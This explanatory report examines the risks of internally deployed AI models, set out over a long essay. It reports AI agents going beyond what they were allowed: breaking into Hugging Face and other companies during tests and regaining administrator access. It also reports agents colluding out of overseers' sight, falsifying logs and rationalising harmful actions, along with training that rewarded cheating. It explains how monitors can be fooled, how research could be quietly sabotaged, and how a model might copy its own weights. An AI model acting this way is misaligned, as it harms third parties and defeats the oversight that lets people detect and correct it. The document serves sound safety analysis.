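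On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later an OpenAI security tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's internal network. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

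OpenAI discovered its part in the attack nine days after it began and a week after the victim had ended it. The discovery followed an alarm about separate activity by agents against OpenAI's own systems. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the connection, although Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence and might have made the connection first.

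The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They also took passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. The harm was modest given how much access the agents gained, because they were looking for clues about a test and had little use for most of what they could reach. An attacker who wanted to do damage could have used the same access to alter models that other people download.

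The incident also shows that safeguards on public models can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly released open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, to help repair the damage that an internal model had done.

### Whether better monitoring would have stopped it

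OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

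These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained both after the incident, and it had used what it learned to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind. A day's warning also helps only if staff act on it. On 27 June they got two weeks' warning and let the run continue.

The second result suggests that the incident is poor evidence about a model that answers employees' questions through a normal product, but better evidence about the unattended agents that companies use for research, which may run without the product's instructions and controls.

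Even after OpenAI understood what had happened, it needed time to find every copy of the model. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still in use and shut that down too. OpenAI had no central stop switch for research at the time. It could restrict access to the weights, but first it had to know where its staff and programs were using them.

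On 19 July, agents running on a second internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. The second model came from the same family as Astra, though OpenAI did not intend to release it. By leaving material behind, one model can influence another without access to its training, so inspecting the training data would not have revealed this influence.

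### Break-ins at three other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and within a day had found six runs in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to detect it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

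In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's passwords to get further into its infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

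Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is fair for the third case, in which the model mostly believed its targets were simulated and stopped when it concluded that one was real.

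It is less convincing for the other two. In all four runs of the first case, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that its newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents.

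Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google got out of the test environment. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems. A configuration error had given the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta confirmed the incident in early August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes on his blog that Gemini hacked three companies in May, which Google confirmed months later, after the other three developers had disclosed their incidents.

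Because one contractor was involved in so many incidents, the incidents are not independent evidence of how careful each developer was. The contractor's role also makes it harder to describe the danger as "inside" a company. These models were internal in that the developer controlled their use, but an outside firm ran the computers that were supposed to contain them.

Anthropic's first incidents and Google's came before the attack on Hugging Face. If they had become public at the time, OpenAI would have had another reason to examine its own tests before July. Anthropic could not have warned anyone, because it did not know about its incidents until it searched for them. A company with no reported incidents may therefore not have looked for any.

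### Pauses, and how far the incidents carry over to staff use

Several developers stopped some of their work in response. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review found the first suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in AI training, but it is weak evidence because it is a machine-written summary. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It paused training again in September, after a model got around the new limits on internet access.

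These pauses set the companies back, so they are good evidence that the companies took the problem seriously. They are weaker evidence that the companies contained it, because the break-ins had already happened. The version of the research model that OpenAI found on 29 July also shows that a pause stops only what a company knows about.

All the break-ins described here happened in tests rather than during employees' everyday work with a model, and the behaviour that led to the largest one first appeared in training. The upload to GitHub by OpenAI's long-running model also happened during an evaluation. Break-ins are more likely in hacking tests than in staff use, because the developer tells the model to attack something and removes the safeguards that would stop it.

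Automated AI research resembles these tests more than staff use of a coding assistant does. It may involve thousands of agents working unsupervised for days on problems that nobody knows how to solve, with a score at the end. The impossible spreadsheet task of 8 May had nothing to do with hacking, yet the agent tried to break through the restrictions around it. The incidents are therefore better evidence about automated research, the use that matters most for the highest-stakes argument, than about internal use in general.

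Before any of this was public, METR had assessed internal agents at the same four companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

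The Hugging Face incident fits this finding fairly well. The agents cooperated for weeks before OpenAI understood what they were doing, and OpenAI began stopping their test runs soon after the alarm of 19 July. But the finding depends on investigators looking for the right thing. OpenAI investigated on 5 July, found the weakness in its software, and then restarted the tests without understanding that agents had been cooperating.

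### Research that goes quietly wrong

People noticed the break-ins because they were clear violations. Hugging Face saw an intruder in its systems, and OpenAI saw a service crash. An agent that damages research may break no rules and stay within its permissions, and nobody outside the company would be in a position to report it.

According to the magazine Transformer, such sabotage might involve a model changing a few numbers, burying an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards ideas that lead nowhere. The magazine compares this to the tobacco industry's decades of misleading studies on smoking and cancer. Small changes are hard to catch in research because nobody knows the right answer in advance. There may be nothing to check a wrong experimental result against, whereas an accountant's wrong figures eventually fail to match the bank's.

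Chance provides further cover. Suppose a company wants to know how often a new model misbehaves, and runs a safety test *n* times. If the true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the measured rate will typically differ from it by about

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the true failure rate on a test is 2%, the standard error over 1,000 runs is 0.44 percentage points. An agent that grades the test and records a quarter of the failures as passes would lower the measured rate to 1.5%. That drop is only slightly more than one standard error, so a researcher who saw 1.5% would have no reason to suspect the grader. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the company would need about 11,000 runs graded honestly and another 11,000 graded by the dishonest agent.

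Checking individual results works much better than repeating the whole experiment. In this example the agent has hidden five failures among 985 recorded passes. A person who reread 100 of those passes at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false entry, but would still not know whether it was a mistake or a lie. The 40% figure holds only if a person can tell a pass from a failure by reading the record.

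The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows how hard that can be. The three researchers had about 1,300 records to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of records. The researchers did not notice some of these errors for some time, and they expect others remain.

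The researchers saw no sign that the agents had made these errors on purpose, but they are not confident they would have detected a deliberate lie. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers worked under severe time pressure, and a team with months to spare would catch more. However, a company racing to release its next model may also be short of time, and its staff may be less suspicious of its tools than outside investigators are.

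OpenAI's training runs in May and June show how misbehaviour can affect a model without any intention to sabotage it. OpenAI later examined the run that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating had become more common as training went on. The training had rewarded the cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July tests. Unauthorised communication by agents also increased during the run. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed.

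In effect, OpenAI trained a model in a damaged environment for weeks and found out why it had bad habits only after the model had attacked another company. This makes part of the scenario in which flaws pass between models more plausible, since undetected misbehaviour in training can affect the resulting model, but it does not show that a model can choose its successor's goals. OpenAI discovered the habits because they led to a dramatic break-in. If the same training had made the model slightly worse at safety research, there might have been no incident to investigate.

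To look for such damage before it causes an incident, a developer can write a risk assessment and let outsiders review it. METR has reviewed several, including Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. For risks from misalignment, METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than an assessment of one model on the day of its release. The OpenAI case supports this view, because an assessment tied to a release would not have covered the research model, which was never meant to be released.

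### Why readable reasoning matters

In the Hugging Face incident, investigators could work out what the agents were trying to do because the agents had written it down. A chain of thought is especially useful when an action looks innocent on its own. An agent that requests a file from an internal service may be installing software or looking for a way to escape, and its reasoning may be the only way to tell which.

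Whether a monitor can read an agent's reasoning affects how many alarms people have to check. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor that sees only the actions flags all the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,100 alarms, and 99% of them are false. If the monitor can also read the reasoning, and this reduces its false alarms to one in 10,000 harmless actions, people have about 200 alarms to check, and half are genuine. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how access to readable reasoning may make a nearly useless monitor practical.

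A METR researcher tested Anthropic's agent monitoring by playing a hostile agent, and he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not see his notes and plans, and METR thinks they would have caught him almost immediately if they could. Current models have to write down their plans for hard tasks, so METR concluded in early 2026 that they would find it very hard to fool the monitors.

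That conclusion depends on how developers build and train their models. METR learned that the most capable model at each of the four companies could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. A new design that let a model do more of its reasoning internally would remove this protection, even if the model was not trying to hide anything. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks may teach a model to write acceptable reasons for whatever it does.

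At least 20% of the July agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in falsifying the logs of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. Yet they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, and their chains of thought openly described plans to falsify the logs. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the model had never learned that anyone might judge it by them.

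A log of commands usually serves as a check on what a model writes about itself, but in this incident the model's reasoning was more accurate than the log. If models also learn to disguise their reasoning, monitors could be unable to rely on either record. A developer can protect its logs by keeping them where agents cannot change them, but it has no equivalent way to force a model to reason honestly.

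Reasoning can also become harder to read without any deception. The passages that OpenAI published are written in shorthand, full of abbreviations and names the agents had given each other. Wijk and colleagues found such passages hard to interpret without a lot of context. They needed other models to read most of them, and those models often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

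Outsiders have little chance to judge whether the reasoning is becoming harder to follow. OpenAI let the investigators see the full chains of thought but, to protect its intellectual property, allowed them to publish only thirty excerpts verbatim.

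## Whether internal-only models raise the risk of weight theft

Monitors, filters and stop switches work only on computers that the developer controls. Someone who copies a model's weights onto other machines avoids all of them. An unreleased model could therefore do harm outside the company even if the developer's staff and agents behaved perfectly.

### What a thief gains

The research organisation RAND (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that weights are worth stealing because they are the end product of the computing power, data and research that make a frontier model expensive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief with a stolen copy could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of training GPT-4. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture,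 but might be able to work it out from the weights.

A stolen model would still have its refusal training, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove such safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model widely. A rival company or government could also use the model for its own AI research, which might erase years of the developer's technological advantage.

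A public product's restrictions would do little to hinder someone who stole the model's weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Fable 5 comes with classifiers that block more requests, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. The classifiers are separate programs, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

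### A risk that outlasts use

If a developer stops using a model, the risks of using it end, but as METR pointed out, someone can steal the weights for as long as they exist. By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI protected customers from the model's faults but did not remove the risk of theft.

If the chance of theft were 2% a year, it would be about 0.2% over six weeks of internal use and nearly 6% over three years in storage. In practice, a model in storage should be safer than one in use, because the developer can keep it offline. The developer can also delete every copy, but it then loses what it spent on training.

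The harm a thief could do with a stolen model usually shrinks over time. A thief who took GPT-4 in late 2022 would have had a model well ahead of anything the public could use, but by 2026 anyone could download a better one. Some dangers last longer. A stolen model that can help make a biological weapon, for example, stays dangerous for as long as public models refuse to give the same help.

### RAND's five security levels

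RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. It then defined five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
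| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology and thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop. Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, although RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

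Developers do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker offered as a personal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

### What Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which thieves it expects to stop. Its ASL-3 standard, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, requires weights to be "highly protected against non-state attackers", according to the company's policy. That same month, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope.

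The policy changed again in February 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that security must now protect against insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect weights from insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4 as a standard. This recommendation does not mean that Anthropic has reached that level itself. The company acknowledged that one company would probably find it difficult or impossible to make its models highly robust against misuse by states.

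In August Anthropic said its protections covered criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They still did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer's protections did. It listed ten controls, including requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave its network. It redacted caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot tell which controls have known weaknesses.

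These admissions are more credible than a claim of strong security would be, because they bring the company little commercial benefit. If they are correct, a determined state might be able to steal either a public or an internal model, and it would choose partly by which was worth more.

### Whether an internal model is easier to steal

Delaney and colleagues write that stealing an internal model is "likely no easier (and possibly harder)" than stealing a public one. They do not explain why, but RAND's report suggests a reason. It identifies five places where a developer must protect a model: training, research, internal deployment, the public programming interface, and computers run by other organisations. Release adds one or both of the last two and usually removes none of the others. A thief who could reach the weights before release can usually still reach them afterwards, and has more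 servers to attack.

A model without customers is also easier to isolate. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a slow enough connection can delay a theft until someone notices it. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a network that can send out only 1 megabyte per second takes about 23 days. A public service cannot work with such a limit. A service that wrote 1,000 words a day for each of a billion users would send out about 6 terabytes of text daily, and a thief could try to hide a copy of the model in that traffic.

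*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes isolation furthest. The draft is for companies that expect to face a state operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. Training and internal deployment would take place on a network with no outside connections, which would be impossible for a chatbot on the internet. Within that network, the weights would sit in separate enclaves where only tested and cryptographically signed code could run.

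However, no developer is known to have built such a network, and the draft aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It is mainly concerned with a company close to fully automating AI research, which OpenAI hopes to do by 2028. Models that need SL5 might therefore exist before SL5 is achievable. Isolation would also slow the company down. The limits on data leaving an enclave might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and some companies may be unwilling to accept that.

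Even if many internal systems and tens of thousands of agents use an unreleased model, this adds less to the risk of weight theft than it seems to, because an agent normally sends requests to the model and gets text back. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require free access to its full weights. The number of people and programs that can read or copy the weights is a better measure of exposure than the number of agents. Researchers who retrain models or study their internal workings probably account for more of that exposure than staff who use the models to write code.

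Timing is a stronger reason to think internal-only models raise the risk of theft. If a developer strengthens its security only in time for public release, a new model could spend its first weeks inside the company with protection designed for its predecessor, and be easier to steal than after release. The developer can avoid this by strengthening security before training, as Anthropic says it did when it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model.

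### Copying a model without its weights

A rival can also imitate a model by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, which RAND counts among the ways to steal a model. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the rival avoids much of the cost of developing the same abilities. eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* reports Anthropic's claim that several Chinese developers have tried to distil its models.

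Developers try to withhold the model's reasoning, which is the most useful material. Anthropic gives customers a summary of it. For Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens and rewrites many of the remarks the model makes between tool calls. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and uses them to make another model noticeably better at high-risk work. When the company trained other models on real transcripts, its defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. It described the defences as not yet highly robust against people who try to get around them.

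*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a related problem at OpenAI. The security company Xint found that a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations, let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. This could have made distillation cheaper.

An advantage of internal use is that the public cannot copy the model's answers. But people outside the staff, such as contractors, may still see them. Contractors had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models on its feedback platforms in less than a year. Copying one in every 13,000 would have produced the 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic considers enough for an attack. However, many of those exchanges may have been with models that were already public.

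Preventing distillation may also make theft more attractive. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it blocks other ways of extracting a model's abilities. Keeping a model internal blocks nearly all of them, so a rival who wants that model has to steal it or persuade an insider to help.

A rival could instead steal the research behind a model. A later RAND report explains that a company can centralise weights on secure servers, but its research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An insider could pass on a better training method without copying a large file. The rival would still have to pay for training, so this route suits a state or a large company better than a criminal group.

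### Unauthorised access to Mythos

No theft of an unreleased frontier model's weights in 2026 is publicly known. The nearest case is unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier.

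One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the group used this person's access and guessed where the model was located. It based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The anonymous source also said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

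This appears to be the breach by contractors that Anthropic later described in its August risk report. Anthropic could cut off the contractors' access quickly once it knew about the breach, but if they had copied the weights, it could not have stopped them from using the model.

The case is still evidence that restricted models can leak through a company's suppliers. The group needed only a contractor's access and information from an earlier leak, whereas RAND's higher security levels are meant for far more capable attackers. It is weaker evidence that weights can be stolen, because a company can guard weights much more closely than access to query a model.

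The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. RAND knew of one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Those leaks became known because the models spread online. A spy agency would want to keep its copy secret, and RAND reports that advanced attackers usually stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Security officials told RAND that most such operations by states never become public.

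### When the thief is the model

A misaligned model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect many defences against spies to work against a model too. A limit on outgoing data, for example, slows the copying whether a person or a model starts it. Their first draft has no measures specifically for model self-copying, however.

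Unlike a spy agency, a model would need to find suitable computers outside the company and keep its developer from noticing the transfer. Mythos Preview's refusal to steal its own weights in Anthropic's 24-hour check is encouraging, but it might have refused only because it recognised the test.

Internal use most clearly adds to the risk of theft by the model itself. An internal agent already works on the developer's network, while a customer's agent normally reaches the model only through the public interface. The agents that gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster in July were trying to get better test scores, but a model trying to escape could have used such access to look for weights.

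Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping most AI-run experiments outside the weight enclaves. Code that trains or runs the protected models would need testing and a signature before it entered an enclave. If agents write most of that code, people will have to approve it, which will slow the research, unless the company finds another way to check it.

### Which models to compare

Keeping a model internal probably makes theft less likely than releasing it, provided the developer protects it at least as well as its public products. But a theft before release may do more harm than one afterwards, because nobody outside the developer has an equally good model to defend themselves with. Suppose release doubled the chance of theft. Keeping the model internal would still lead to more expected harm from theft if a theft before release did more than twice as much damage as one afterwards.

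The argument that internal use carries the highest stakes depends on comparing a company's strongest internal model with its weaker public one. The company holds both, so a thief can choose between them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A government that wanted to speed up its own AI research would have good reason to choose Model 2. Delaney and colleagues warn that a growing gap between internal and public models would make the internal ones more attractive to thieves. This is consistent with their claim that an internal model is no easier to steal, which concerns the difficulty of theft rather than its value.

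METR notes that secrecy offers some protection, since thieves cannot plan to steal a model they have never heard of. But that protection may not last long. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a leaked company post described the model's dramatically better results in coding and cybersecurity. Intelligence services could likewise infer from OpenAI's mathematical proofs that the company had a model worth stealing.

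The internal model is stronger, so its theft would be more dangerous, even if it is somewhat harder to steal. Much of that danger comes from training the model and keeping its weights, and would remain if staff never used it. Internal use adds to the danger mainly by putting the weights on more machines and giving agents access to the network that protects the weights.

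## How much the case depends on automated AI research

The case that internal use carries the highest stakes depends partly on how fast AI takes over AI research. A stolen or misused model can do more damage the further it is ahead of the models that defenders have. If internal models speed up AI research, that lead could grow quickly without outsiders knowing. Flaws inherited from earlier models also become more plausible as AI does more of the research, as do coups. Some other dangers would remain even if no model ever improved its successor.

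### Most of the code, but not twice the progress

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the company has not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. These facts are compatible because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments to finish and interpret the results. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, then

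speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If AI makes half of the research work ten times as fast, research as a whole runs only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would run at most twice as fast. If AI makes nine tenths of the work ten times as fast, research runs 5.3 times as fast.

At a hypothetical company, writing code takes up 40% of researchers' time, and AI writes 90% of that code at ten times human speed. Then *f* is 36%, and research runs about 1.5 times as fast. The company could truthfully announce that AI writes 90% of its code and still be far from doubling its progress.

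Automation speeds up AI research most when it reaches the last few tasks. If AI does its share of the work a hundred times as fast as people, raising that share from 90% to 99% increases the overall speed-up from about 9 times to about 50 times. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe the same effect in terms of staff effort. Once AI can do 95% of the tasks, people can all work on the remaining 5%, which then get 20 times as much effort as before.

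### When progress would feed itself

If a company's AI tools doubled the speed of its research and then stopped improving, its progress would be faster but steady. Progress accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even though researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

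If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three papers, which takes them a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually slow progress, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The equation behind this comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same model to AI. Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of computers, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

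growth rate of *S* = *c* × *L*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*),

where *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra labour helps, and *β* measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *L* grows in proportion to *S*, because better software means more or better AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*). It rises as the software improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words if

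*r* = *λ*/*β* > 1.

With *β* = 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last if *r* is 1.2, and 1.23 times as long if *r* is 0.7. Eth and Davidson fix *λ* at 1 instead, which makes those ratios 0.89 and 1.35. So *r* alone determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply.

Progress could be fast enough to matter even if it is slowing. Eth and Davidson consider a company whose software doubles in a month when AI first takes over all the research. If *r* is 0.7, progress slows and the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but the software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If *r* is 3, progress speeds up and the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

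Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research on it grew. For computer vision, the research group Epoch AI put *r* at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, Eth and Davidson's best guess was 1 to 4.

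These estimates are a weak basis for a forecast. Several of the fields they cover have little in common with today's language models, and for computer vision Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. The estimates still show that an *r* above 1 would not be unusual for software.

### Whether computing power sets the pace

All these estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing power almost every year. AI research relies on experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might discover little more than a thousand would.

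Larger computers may also have made some of the discoveries possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. They consider an extreme case in which

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips.

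Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. With so much AI labour, a company could check each experiment for mistakes before it starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. It could also concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as giving existing models better tools and instructions.

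The reply is weaker if experiments have to grow with the models. Tests on a model the size of GPT-3 may reveal little about one thousands of times larger. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their best guess for *r* to between 0.5 and 2 when the stock of computers is fixed, so progress might or might not accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues say that the most direct attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive.

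Training the largest models also often takes months, but better algorithms could shorten it. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. A company would have to use some of its gains to shorten training instead of improving the model, so training would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

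The supply of chips is growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. This growth makes an acceleration more likely than it would be with fixed hardware, but it also makes the cause harder to identify, because a company that improves quickly may have done so by buying more chips.

### What companies and workers reported in 2026

By Anthropic's most direct measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August. If those tasks had taken no time and Claude had given no help with the rest, research would have run only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure is presumably higher, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so the measure depends on AI judgement.

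The company's other figures are more dramatic. In a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, its staff put their productivity gain from Claude at about fourfold, though people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help. The number of lines of code that each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but agents can produce a lot of code that does little for research.

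A less publicised result may be more important. Anthropic compared the decisions its researchers made during their work with those Claude would have made. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Choosing what to try next is one of the tasks people were expected to keep longest, and in the speed-up formula, slow tasks limit the overall gain.

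Pistillo records that OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. A system that needs this much help can save a researcher a lot of time, but a company would need a great many supervisors to run a million copies of it.

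OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. A chart that Willison discusses shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after July, and Willison guesses that this was when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the model changed how OpenAI did research about a month before any customer could use it. The chart doesn't show whether researchers discover more by using agents.

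Outside the leading companies, the reported gains are smaller. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked, and the reported gains were between 1.4-fold and twofold. Gains in value and speed can differ widely. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data in minutes instead of days, but would never have spent days on it without AI.

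Such answers are only estimates, because people can't observe what they would have produced without AI. A controlled trial in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, though today's tools are much better. METR's later trials had selection problems, meaning that the people or tasks in them were not typical. METR hopes to reduce these problems with shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay (METR, 2026). For now, the best evidence about research inside frontier companies comes from the companies themselves.

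### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, used figures like these to estimate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if

*r* × *u* × *k* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, as before, *u* is the extra research effort a company gets from a slightly more capable model, and *k* is the extra capability it gets from slightly better algorithms.

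They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They set *r* at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had each roughly tripled every year, and *k* at 6.5. So *u* has to exceed about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this standard, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

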